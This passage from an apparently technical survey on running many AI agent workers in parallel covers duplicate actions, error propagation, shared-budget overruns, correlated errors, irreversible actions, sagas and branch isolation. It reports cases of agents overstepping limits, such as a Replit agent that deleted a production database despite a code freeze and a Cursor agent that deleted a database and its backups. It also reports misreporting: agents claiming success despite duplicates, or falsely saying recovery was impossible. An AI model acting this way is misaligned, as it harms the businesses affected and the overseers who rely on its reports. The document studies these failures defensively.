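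Mediratta and colleagues object that taking turns is impractical when hundreds of developers send agents to one codebase. They are right if every agent has to wait for every other. Most requests in a large company probably don't affect one another, so only those that do would need to wait. However, Nikolaev's experiments showed how hard it is to predict which requests will affect each other.

The rule may also be stricter than necessary. In Muku's experiment, eight workers wrote compatible code at the same time because a plan had already settled the shared decision. Mediratta and colleagues had one agent read both requests and delegate each to a subagent without writing any code itself. With Opus 4.8, this succeeded on 58% of contradictory and 77% of complementary tasks, close to the results of a single agent, though the open models' results dropped further. A single decision-maker may give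 much of the benefit of a single writer if it can identify the decisions that matter before the work starts, which Muku did by hand.

### When read-only workers disagree

Workers that only read can also return incompatible conclusions. One may read an old document and report that a company stores prices in dollars, while another reads the current code and reports cents. Yan warned in 2025 that the main agent then has to resolve the contradiction without having seen everything its workers saw.

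Groups can also agree on the wrong answer. In another Anthropic experiment, four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favored the worse option, but some agents had additional facts that should have led the group to the better one. After a discussion, groups running Claude Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models tested. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. A stronger model can therefore considerably narrow the gap between a group and a fully informed agent, though sharing facts and voting is easier than agreeing on the design of a program.

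Conflicting reports are easier to reconcile before anyone acts on them. In the price example, the orchestrator can compare two short statements, check the current code, and discard the wrong report, losing only the computation already used. If one worker had first written code that assumed dollars and the other had written code that assumed cents, someone would have to find every calculation and test that relied on the wrong unit. If the code had already run on live accounts, they would also have to correct the stored amounts and any bills sent to customers.

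This advantage depends on the orchestrator noticing the disagreement, and more reading can't always resolve it. In another of Muku's experiments, a project contained two equally plausible login systems, and only an earlier team decision established which one to use. Opus 4.8 and Haiku both chose the wrong system in every run without a record of that decision, and the right one in every run with it. An orchestrator that gets conflicting advice on such a question can still ask a person before any code depends on the answer.

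## How errors and duplicate actions build up across workers

Parallel workers can do more damage together than their individual mistakes would suggest. One worker may rely on another's mistake (*propagation*). Several workers may carry out the same action, or one worker may repeat it when retrying (*duplication*). Actions that are acceptable on their own may exceed a limit together (*accumulation*). Copies of one model may all make the same mistake (*common error*). All four can occur even when workers only produce text, but they are harder to correct once workers have acted.

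### Propagation

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated companies in which AI agents with different roles pass information to one another. In one case, a meeting transcript recorded that a finance manager personally leaned toward giving a customer an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A later summary left out that qualification, the customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the final email to the customer presented the discount as approved.

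In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the committee had approved the discount or even received the request. The error most often began in the database's status field. The first summary of the deal misstated the decision in 2% of cases, but when the agents went through the process a second time, the new summary misstated it in 40%. By then the agents were probably treating the first round's records as fact. Checking for stale reads would not have helped, because the database entry was up to date but wrong.

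In 60 of the 96 cases where an error appeared during a handoff, later steps stopped it before it reached the customer. How far an error spreads depends on how many workers read each entry and how often they repeat what they find. Suppose r workers read each entry, and each repeats an error with probability a. One wrong entry then leads to ar new ones on average. With a = 0.4 and two readers, ar is 0.8, and the errors die out after an average total of five wrong entries, including the first. With three readers, ar is 1.2, and the errors can keep multiplying for as long as new workers read them.

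It is hard to know in advance how many agents will read a file in a shared workspace. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) points out that such a file remains after the session that wrote it ends, and that many agents can read it in any order.

### Duplication after an unclear failure

Suppose a worker asks a billing service to charge a customer $25, and the request times out. The charge may have failed, it may have gone through without the reply arriving, or the request may still be on its way. The worker may charge the customer $50 if it tries again, or nothing if it gives up.

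*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how nine models handle such failures when using simulated services for billing, email and similar work. The models' instructions were to perform every action exactly once. The table gives the results for the six strongest models.

| What happened to the original request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
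| It was still on its way when the worker's wait ran out | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

After a timeout, the models usually checked whether the action had taken effect. This works if only the reply was lost. If the request is still on its way, the check finds nothing, the worker sends a second request, and both eventually go through. If the network delivers a request twice, the worker sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check.

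All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request still caused a duplicate, nearly all of them on services whose lookups lag. Li proves that checking alone cannot rule out duplicates unless the worker knows the longest time a request can take to arrive. The strongest models caused fewer duplicates on services without a lookup (13%) than on services with one (28% to 31%), because they usually asked a human operator when they had no way to check.

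Idempotency keys, which let a service recognize a repeated request, helped much more. When every write accepted one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that whether a model reuses a key can depend on wording. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when a second, unneeded key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two related models reused the valid key every time. It is therefore safer for the software around the model to attach the key and keep it fixed.

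An orchestrator that relies on workers' reports will miss most of these duplicates. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, Li's agents reported completing the task.

### Duplicated work among coding agents

Li's tests used one worker at a time, so duplicates don't require fan-out. With fan-out, they can also happen when nothing has failed, because several workers may choose the same task. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, measured this with up to 32 simulated coding agents that chose tasks from a shared pool. The agents were scripts following fixed rules, not language models, and the tasks were abstract units of work, not real code.

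The agents worked under three arrangements. In the first, they chose tasks freely. In the second, they had to take a *lease*, a temporary exclusive claim on a task, before starting it. In the third, they took leases and also checked a shared record of finished tasks. The table gives the results for 32 agents.

| Arrangement | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
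|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Leases only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and shared task records | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

At a 78% duplication rate, the agents repeated about 3.5 tasks for every one they finished for the first time. Leases reduced this to about 1.8. They did not reduce it further because a lease only stops two agents from working on a task at the same time. Suppose agent A leases task 7, finishes it and releases the lease. Agent B then finds task 7 free and does it again. With a shared record of finished tasks, B would see that A had finished it and choose another.

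The same gap can cause repeated side effects. If ten workers all have to refund the same customer and each waits for the lease, the customer gets ten refunds, one after another. A record of the first refund would prevent the other nine, provided every worker checks it after obtaining the lease. A worker that checks only before then may miss a refund that another worker issues while it waits.

The drop to 0% shows that the method can work when agents follow the rules, but not how well language models would follow them. Sarkar's leases are only advisory, so an agent can ignore them. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of CORAL, a research system in which real coding agents share notes and choose their own experiments. Two agents built the same feature from the same starting point and got the same score. They overlapped again on the next feature, even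 though one had posted a note claiming it.

In Zhang and colleagues' own system, an Advisor agent reviews the results so far and assigns each worker a different experiment. When the researchers removed these assignments, the workers repeatedly built the same feature. The Advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens, so preventing the duplication took far fewer tokens than repeating the work would have.

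### Accumulation

Another simulation by Ma and colleagues had agents in five customer-service roles, including billing and retention. Each agent could grant a customer credit up to its own limit, but the company allowed no more than $40 in total. The agents exceeded this cap in 47 of 60 runs, even though they dealt with the customer one after another and could look up earlier credits. Under stronger pressure to meet performance targets, they granted more credit and checked less often.

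Working in parallel makes even a careful check unreliable. If two agents look up the history at the same moment, neither finds an earlier payment, and each can then grant $25, for a total of $50. Someone reviewing either payment alone would find nothing wrong. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves more generally that agents that each check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. It suggests either a central ledger that checks the total before each payment takes effect or a fixed share of the budget for each agent. Fixed shares need less coordination, but one agent can't use what another has left over.

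Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a larger case with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerated up to $250,000 a day in losses that it could not recover by cancelling or reselling. A price alert then gave every agent a good reason to buy at once. Every purchase was within the agent's individual limit, but the total exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit.

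In the simulation, the total stayed within the limit with ten agents but reached 9.7 times the limit with 200 and 48 times with 1,000. Under the simulation's assumptions, each agent adds about 4.8% of the limit, so about 21 agents use it up. The total grows in proportion to the number of workers, which is slower than the growth in conflicts between pairs of workers. The harm may still appear suddenly, because nothing goes wrong until the total crosses the limit.

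Stopping all the agents once losses reached the limit worked only if the loss figures were up to date. With a delay, losses reached 2.2 times the limit because the agents had already placed the orders. A shared ledger that set aside part of the budget before each purchase kept every run within the limit. But it allowed only 14% of the purchases that the alert had prompted, so the company would miss most of the chance to buy early.

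### Common error

Just as the purchasing agents all reacted to the same alert, copies of one model can all run into the same problem. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 Claude agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked well in parallel while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each could take a different one. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

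The agents already claimed tasks through lock files, but compiling the kernel was in effect one large task. A new test program compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the new compiler. Different agents then ran into different bugs, so they could work in parallel again.

When 16 copies of a worker fix the same bug, they duplicate work, though their fixes may be right. When they all make the same mistake, comparing their results won't reveal it, and another copy reviewing the work may also overlook it. Suppose a worker and a reviewer would each get 10% of tasks wrong, and the reviewer overlooks the worker's error whenever both fail on the same task. If their errors are independent, both fail on 1% of tasks. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the error rate. At ρ = 0.6, this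 is 6.4%, so the reviewer catches only 36% of the worker's errors instead of 90%.

Using a different model as the reviewer should help, but probably not enough to make the errors independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models on rough numerical estimates, compared with 0.906 for two answers from the same model. It found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors than models from different families. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors were more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. It used multiple-choice questions, which may explain the difference. If accurate models do share more errors, replacing a weak reviewer with a strong one may help less than the strong model's score suggests.

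Errors that workers share can multiply real harm, as when four of Anthropic's test runs attacked the same organization because of the same faulty setup. They can also trigger the other mechanisms. For example, if several workers write the same wrong value into different records, a later worker that compares the records will find that they agree.

### What the 17.2 and 4.4 figures measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while centrally coordinated agents amplify them 4.4 times. These widely cited figures suggest that errors build up quickly in groups. The study compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six benchmarks. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, and gave single agents and teams similar computing budgets.

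The main comparison used three working agents per team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralized teams, an orchestrator gave the agents tasks and checked their work. In decentralized teams, the agents debated with one another. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also let the agents exchange messages.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent | Reported error amplification |
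|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column measures the extra computation caused by coordination failures, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the tokens in the agents' records. The 17.2 for independent teams therefore does not mean that they made 17.2 times as many mistakes. Kim and colleagues also define a second measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The third column gives this ratio, calculated from the average success rates.

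The 17.2 figure cannot be a ratio of failure rates, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the time and even a team that always failed would have a ratio of only 1.87. The figure is easy to misread this way, partly because the paper's own summary describes individual mistakes cascading to the final output. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites 17.2 alongside a theorem that defines amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities. If a job fails whenever any of n independent agents fails, that ratio is [1 − (1 − p)^n] / p, where p is one agent's failure probability. The ratio cannot exceed n, which was three in these teams.

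The factor also had no significant effect on success in Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis once they accounted for other features of coordination. Its effect did not clearly grow with the number of tools.

None of the six benchmarks required lasting changes to real systems. The finance tasks involved research and calculation, and the planning tasks took place in a simulated version of Minecraft. According to *Agents that Matter* (2026), BrowseComp-Plus replaces live web search with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The two programming and command-line benchmarks ran in isolated containers. *WorkBench* (2024) comes closest to ordinary office work, with tasks such as sending emails and changing calendars, but its tools alter local test databases, not real accounts.

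Some of these tasks had side effects inside the test environment. But Kim and colleagues used one amplification factor per arrangement across all six benchmarks, so the figures can't show whether errors spread further when agents changed records than when they only read them.

In the study, teams did better than single agents on some tasks and worse on others. Centralized teams scored 80.8% higher on the finance tasks, while independent teams scored 70% lower on the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on earlier ones. Later evidence is also mixed. *PACE* (2026) reports that 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies scored slightly below their baselines on average. In *Agensh* (2026), going from one coding agent to 128 raised the average share of tests passed from 19.3% to 28.8% with the same six-hour limit. Larger teams can therefore accomplish more even if some of their errors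 spread.

### The same mechanisms without side effects

Errors can spread through workers' summaries even if the workers only return text. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how agents can adopt one false claim as a premise and repeat it until the whole group agrees. An orchestrator that notices can discard every summary and start new workers from the unchanged original documents. But if a worker has written the claim into a customer database, new workers may read it there and trust it.

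A clean rerun also has to leave out the old conversations. In another CORAL run that Zhang and colleagues studied, the agents stopped making progress after 231 million tokens and kept declaring their solutions optimal. Restarting them did not help, because each agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop. The agents made no tool calls in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions, while total token use rose to a billion. Zhang and colleagues' system instead starts every worker in a new session with only selected information, such as the best program so far and its measured score.

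Duplicated computation wastes money but does no other damage, whereas ten refunds for the same order would require someone to recover nine of them.

Workers that act and workers that only compute differ less in how their costs accumulate, because discarding an answer doesn't refund the computation. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 cases in which AI agents overran their budgets. It also tests a setup in which three workers share a budget of 60 units and each expects its next call to cost 31. Each worker checks the budget before its call but records the cost only afterwards, so all three can pass the check before any records its spending. Reserving the expected cost in advance prevents this. The overrun adds to the operator's bill, but unlike excess purchases or emails, it leaves no orders to cancel or recipients to contact.

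A clean rerun does little to correct an error the workers share, because the same model with the same documents will probably make the same mistake. Changing models helps only somewhat. At a correlation of 0.591, 30 answers from 30 different models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. An orchestrator that suspects a shared error needs evidence from another source, such as a calculation, a test or a person who knows the answer. If the workers have only produced text, the orchestrator can look for that evidence before anyone acts on the mistake.

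## Actions that cannot be undone

After a worker acts on a mistake, somebody has to reverse the action as well as find the mistake. Software for AI agents offers several operations with names like "undo" and "rollback", but they restore different things.

### Memory, outside state and compensation

Suppose a worker holds an airline seat, reserves a hotel room and emails the customer a confirmation. The customer reads the email, and then the trip falls through.

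The operator can reload the worker's conversation from before the booking, but this has no effect on the airline, the hotel or the customer. The worker then has no record of the booking and may make it again.

Releasing the seat hold restores the outside state, since the airline can sell the seat as if the worker had never held it. Cancelling the hotel room is only a compensation, because the customer gets rid of the unwanted room but loses the cancellation fee. The worker can at best send a correction to the email, but the customer has still read the first message and may already have asked for the days off.

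*Revisable by Design* (2026) describes an agent's state as a pair, with its context and beliefs in one part and the changes it has caused in the outside world in the other. Pure computation changes only the first part, but when a worker has tools, the two parts can stop matching. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of an agent's progress, brings back its memory but doesn't unsend an email or cancel a booking.

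It can also be useful to rewind the environment without erasing the agent's memory. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent that has taken a wrong turn can ask to return to an earlier state while keeping a lesson about what went wrong. This prevents a worker from forgetting that it made a booking and making it again, but it requires an environment that software can rewind, which rules out actions that involve a real airline or customer.

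### Real actions and sagas

Database engineers worked on this problem long before there were AI agents. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Jim Gray defines a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or none do. If a transaction fails halfway, the system must undo the completed steps, so Gray sorts actions by whether they need to be undone and whether they can be. A change to a temporary file does not need to be undone. A change to a database record is "protected", so the system can and must undo it. "Real" actions cannot be undone, and Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

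Gray illustrates the limit with the Greek myth of Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string as he walked into the Labyrinth to kill the Minotaur. The string served as a log, a record that let him reverse each step and get out. But the Minotaur was not a protected object, so it stayed dead. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave the examples of drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile, which people can compensate for but not undo. Gray's rule is to delay real actions until the transaction commits, and Atomix treats emails the same way.

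Bookings don't fit this scheme well. Gray describes a travel agent who arranges flights, a car and hotel rooms for a customer who then cancels. The customer sees one transaction, but the airline and the hotel each see a finished one. The travel agent can't withdraw these alone and has to run a second transaction, called a compensating transaction, to cancel the first. Gray proposed that each completed step should return the details of its compensating transaction, for the system to store in case it needs them. If all else failed, that transaction might send a person a message asking for help.

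Garcia-Molina and Salem developed this approach for databases in *Sagas* (1987). Long transactions hold on to records and delay shorter ones, so they proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions amend the steps that did. Usually, each step has a compensating step, and these run in reverse order. If a worker books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight.

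A saga therefore guarantees less than an ordinary transaction. Everyone can see its early steps before the saga finishes, and according to arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software designers, compensation does not erase what others have already seen. The guide also describes a "pivot", a step after which the saga can only go forward. In the travel booking, the email belongs after the pivot, once there are no bookings left that could fail.

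Several systems apply sagas to AI agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails, while STRATUS has a separate agent that keeps a list of executed actions and reverts them. SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the compensating actions, so they may contain errors.

### When compensation fails

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the worker must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The confirmation email fails the last condition as soon as the customer reads it.

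Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that AI agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they rated 115 as irreversible. These are draft ratings, and when one of the pair reviewed 148 tools with an AI's help, only 75 of his ratings matched the draft. But 67 of the other 73 were higher, so the draft probably doesn't overcount the tools whose effects are hard to reverse.

Compensation can also fail because others have built on the action's effect. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, someone else then edited it, and the researchers tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the other person's work in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the other person had changed a different paragraph. Where both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged.

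Databases and version histories had the same problem. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table also deleted that row. The database then matched its original state, so a check against that state would have missed the loss. In a project's version history, a command meant to remove the agent's last change instead removed a contributor's later change and kept the agent's.

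In all these tests, the second change came after the first had finished. Waghmare and Sufi did not test simultaneous writes, which parallel workers would often make.

Parallel work makes this kind of failure more likely even if the tools stay the same. Suppose each worker changes the same file once an hour on average, at random moments, and someone tries to undo one worker's edit ten minutes later. With one other worker on the project, the chance that someone else has changed the file since that edit is about 15%. With nine others, it is about 78%.

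As a partial remedy, Gray suggested recording the change itself instead of the old and new values. Suppose one worker adds a delivery of 20 units to a stock of 100, another adds 30, and the first delivery turns out to be an error. Restoring the value from before the first delivery would set the stock to 100 and lose the second delivery. Subtracting 20 gives the correct figure of 130. This works because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. Gray wrote that nobody knew how far the method would generalize, but it doesn't work when two workers rewrite the same sentence.

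Finally, the compensating action can go wrong. A request to cancel a hotel room can time out, and a backup can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season, and the editors have to redo the work because the backup failed.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery under deliberately harsh conditions. Each tool call in a set of retail tasks had a 30% chance of a fault, and the faults included failures during compensation. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks cleanly and restarting from checkpoints completed 53%, while several other methods, including a version of saga compensation, completed at most 7%. Ordinary calls also had faults, so the results don't show how much of the damage came from failed compensations.

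These failures matter more when an orchestrator uses compensation to undo the samples it rejects. A saga needs its compensating steps only when something goes wrong, which its designers hope is rare. If ten workers each book a trip and the orchestrator keeps one, it has to cancel nine bookings even when nothing goes wrong. With three steps per booking, that takes 27 compensating actions. If each action independently succeeds 98% of the time, all 27 succeed only 58% of the time, compared with 94% for the three steps of a single cancelled trip.

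### Measuring what an action puts out of reach

AI safety researchers became interested in reversibility because they wanted to train agents to avoid unnecessary damage without having to list everything the agents must not break.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test of whether an agent avoids actions it cannot undo, based on the puzzle game Sokoban. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it somewhere the agent can still move it. The agent's reward does not depend on where the box ends up, but a hidden score subtracts 10 points if the box is in a corner and 5 if it is against a wall.

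*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows why it doesn't work to penalize an agent for any action after which it can't return to where it started. The penalty reaches its maximum after the first irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Even the safe route in the box test is penalized as irreversible. The agent can push the box back, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting position. Both routes get the full penalty, so the agent takes the shorter, unsafe one.

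Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many states an action puts out of reach:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

Here c is the current state, and b is a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing at its last step. The sum runs over every state s in S, the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of states in S. In the simplest version, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't, so d is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. Training subtracts d, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the reward.

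If there are ten states and all can be reached from the baseline, an action that makes one unreachable has a penalty of 0.1, and one that makes six unreachable has a penalty of 0.6. Once the box is in a corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so it learns to take the longer route. Agents with this penalty performed almost perfectly on the box test, while agents with the simpler penalty did no better than agents with no penalty.

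The formula's main weakness is how much computation it requires. It compares reachability between all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues found impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld. A database with 300 yes-or-no fields has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. The formula also gives every state the same weight, so losing a customer's only record can count for no more than losing a temporary file. The researchers suggested that people could supply weights.

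The choice of baseline matters too, especially when others act in the same environment. In another of their tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because once the customer eats it, the agent can't return to a state with uneaten sushi. An agent trained this way might block other workers' legitimate changes.

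Comparing with inaction avoids this but can miss some damage. If two workers delete the same file at the same moment, neither gets a penalty, because the other would have deleted it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example of one agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

Later work replaced the list of states with a set of possible goals, which can be far smaller. The new measure, called attainable utility, tracks how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each goal. It also solved the box test in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a larger test world with living patterns that an agent can destroy, still described both measures as not ready for large, changing environments. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*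 (2022) reports progress in that world. From the same starting position, an agent trained only to reach its goal destroyed fragile green patterns on the way, while one trained with attainable utility left them intact.

These methods shape how an agent learns, whereas most current software for language-model workers relies on labels that developers assign to tools. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) starts to connect the two lines of research. It gives the box test to newer agents, along with text versions of the same problem, such as a database migration. In its version of the box test, pushing the box into the corner earns 45 visible points but is worth only 35, while the detour earns 43 and is worth 43. An agent that saw only the visible score would push the box into the corner, doing lasting damage to gain two visible points.

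### Agents that deleted production data

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported on social media that a single programming agent from the company Replit had deleted his production database, which holds the live data that a business and its customers depend on. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin had told the agent not to touch anything because of a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got the data back.

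Vanlightly describes another case with a single agent, in which Google's Gemini CLI was supposed to move a user's files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded and moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it searched for the files, wrongly assuming they still existed. The Replit agent had made the opposite mistake of concluding that recovery was impossible. Neither agent's account was a reliable guide to repairing the damage, which is a good reason to keep backups and recovery tools outside a worker's control.

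*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in Cursor, a programming tool, wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) names the company as PocketOS and reports that the agent also deleted the backups. Again, one agent did all the damage. If Smith is right about the backups, it also removed the most obvious way to restore the data.

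### Whether irreversibility belongs to the tool

These cases are good evidence that whether workers can take irreversible actions depends on their tools, not on how many run in parallel. A single worker with permission to delete a database was enough to delete it, which even a hundred workers with read-only access could not have done.

*Revisable by Design* takes a similar position. It gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, which it treats as fixed by the task's tools and known before the work starts.

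In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, whether an action could be undone depended on the circumstances. Deleting a newly created table cleanly undid its creation only until somebody else added a row. After a browser tab was closed, Firefox could restore unsaved text from a plain text box but not from an editor with formatting, while Safari could restore neither. So a tool limits what anyone can undo, but what happens after the call, including what other workers do, determines how much of that remains possible.

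The objection is stronger for actions that are irreversible as soon as they are taken. Adding workers doesn't make a sent email harder to recall, but it can change how many such emails go out before anyone stops them.

### A five-minute detection delay

Suppose a faulty instruction makes each worker send one wrong email a minute, each to a different customer. A person notices and stops all the workers five minutes after they start. The last column of the table shows how long the workers would take to send 20 wrong emails if nobody stopped them.

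| Workers | Wrong emails before the stop | Time until 20 wrong emails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 50 | 2 minutes |
| 100 | 500 | 12 seconds |

Suppose each worker sends one wrong email a minute and a person notices after five minutes. If the company can tolerate 20 wrong emails, a single worker leaves the person 15 minutes to spare. Ten workers reach that limit in two minutes, three minutes before the person notices. In general, N workers that each act a times a minute take N × a × D actions before a person notices at D minutes, so the number of irreversible actions grows in proportion to the number of workers.

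Parallel workers can take more irreversible actions before someone stops them, even when a single worker has the same job as the whole group. Suppose the job is to send 50 emails, and the tools, instructions and planned tool calls are the same in both arrangements. A single worker sends one email a minute, so stopping it after five minutes prevents 45 emails. Ten workers at the same speed have sent all 50 by then, so stopping them prevents none.

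This example assumes that all the workers share the error. If only one of the ten is faulty, it sends five wrong emails, the same number it would send if it worked alone. But there is more likely to be a faulty worker among ten than when there is only one.

More workers also produce more signs of trouble. Suppose one wrong email in 20 prompts an immediate complaint. The first complaint then comes, on average, with the 20th wrong email, and a larger group only reaches that point sooner. But if the person needs five minutes to read the complaint and stop the workers, a single worker sends five more wrong emails in that time and ten workers send 50. The average totals are 25 and 70, so the larger group still does more damage, but less than three times as much rather than ten times.

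Making one worker faster has the same effect as adding more workers. One worker that sends ten emails a minute does as much damage as ten workers that each send one a minute. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes a case in which Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or more than 450 a second. When one command can destroy everything, as at PocketOS, nobody has time to intervene even if there is only one worker. Fan-out therefore shortens the time to intervene mainly when harm builds up from many smaller actions, such as emails, orders and refunds.

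Some tools let users undo an action for a short time. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen notes that Gmail gives users 30 seconds to take back an email. After a five-minute delay, a user could take back only the emails sent in the last 30 seconds.

A person could instead check every action, but one reviewer could not keep up with a large group of workers. miclchen roughly estimates that a person needs two to five minutes to review 20 routine actions. At that rate, one reviewer could keep up with four to ten workers that each act once a minute, and a hundred such workers would need 10 to 25 reviewers working without a break.

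## Isolating branches and delaying their effects

If nobody can review every action in time, an operator can keep actions from taking effect until the orchestrator has chosen a branch. One method gives each branch its own copy of whatever it may change, so the orchestrator can delete the losing copies. Another lets branches use real systems but holds back emails, payments and other permanent actions until the orchestrator has chosen. Each method makes some actions as easy to discard as text, but neither works for every action.

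### Copying files with BranchFS

Giving each of ten programming agents its own copy of the project folder isolates them, but the copying is slow if the folder is large. With *copy-on-write*, the branches share the original files, and the system copies a file only when a branch first changes it. *Fork, Explore, Commit* describes BranchFS, a Linux file system that works this way.

Suppose three workers try to fix the same bug. In the fork step, BranchFS makes the project folder read-only and gives each worker an empty layer on top of it. When worker A first edits main.py during exploration, BranchFS copies the file into A's layer and uses that copy for A's later reads and writes. B and C still see the original. If A deletes a file, a marker in A's layer hides the original from A alone.

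If A's fix passes the tests, A commits. BranchFS applies A's deletions and changed files to the project folder and invalidates B and C, whose layers are now based on out-of-date files. Only the first branch to commit is kept, so BranchFS never has to combine two branches. If a worker fails, BranchFS deletes its layer and leaves the project folder unchanged. A branch can also have branches of its own, so a worker can try two variants of its fix and commit only the better one to its own layer.

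The copies add little delay for a worker that reasons for seconds between actions. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000, and committing one megabyte of changes took 2.1 milliseconds. Read speed for large files was about a fifth of normal in the basic mode and 82% of normal in a faster mode.

Committing the first branch that succeeds favors workers that declare themselves finished too soon. As an alternative, a Python library that comes with BranchFS offers best-of-N, which lets all the branches finish and commits the one with the highest score.

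BranchFS isolates only files. If a worker sends an email or changes a record on another server, deleting the worker's layer doesn't reverse that. File isolation is also incomplete, because a link that points outside the branch leads to the real file. The developers had also not yet built the operating-system function they proposed for ending a branch's processes.

Making the original read-only is practical for a project that one orchestrator controls, but a shop can't freeze its order database while ten workers run. Suppose 50 orders arrive while a branch spends 20 minutes working on a copy of the database. Replacing the live database with the copy would erase all 50. The operator would instead have to check that what the branch had read was still true, then apply the branch's changes to the live database. Working on a copy keeps the losing branches from changing the shop's data, but the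 winning branch can still act on outdated information.

### Copying whole machines

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They change files, program settings and open windows, so developers usually give each run its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can save, copy and delete.

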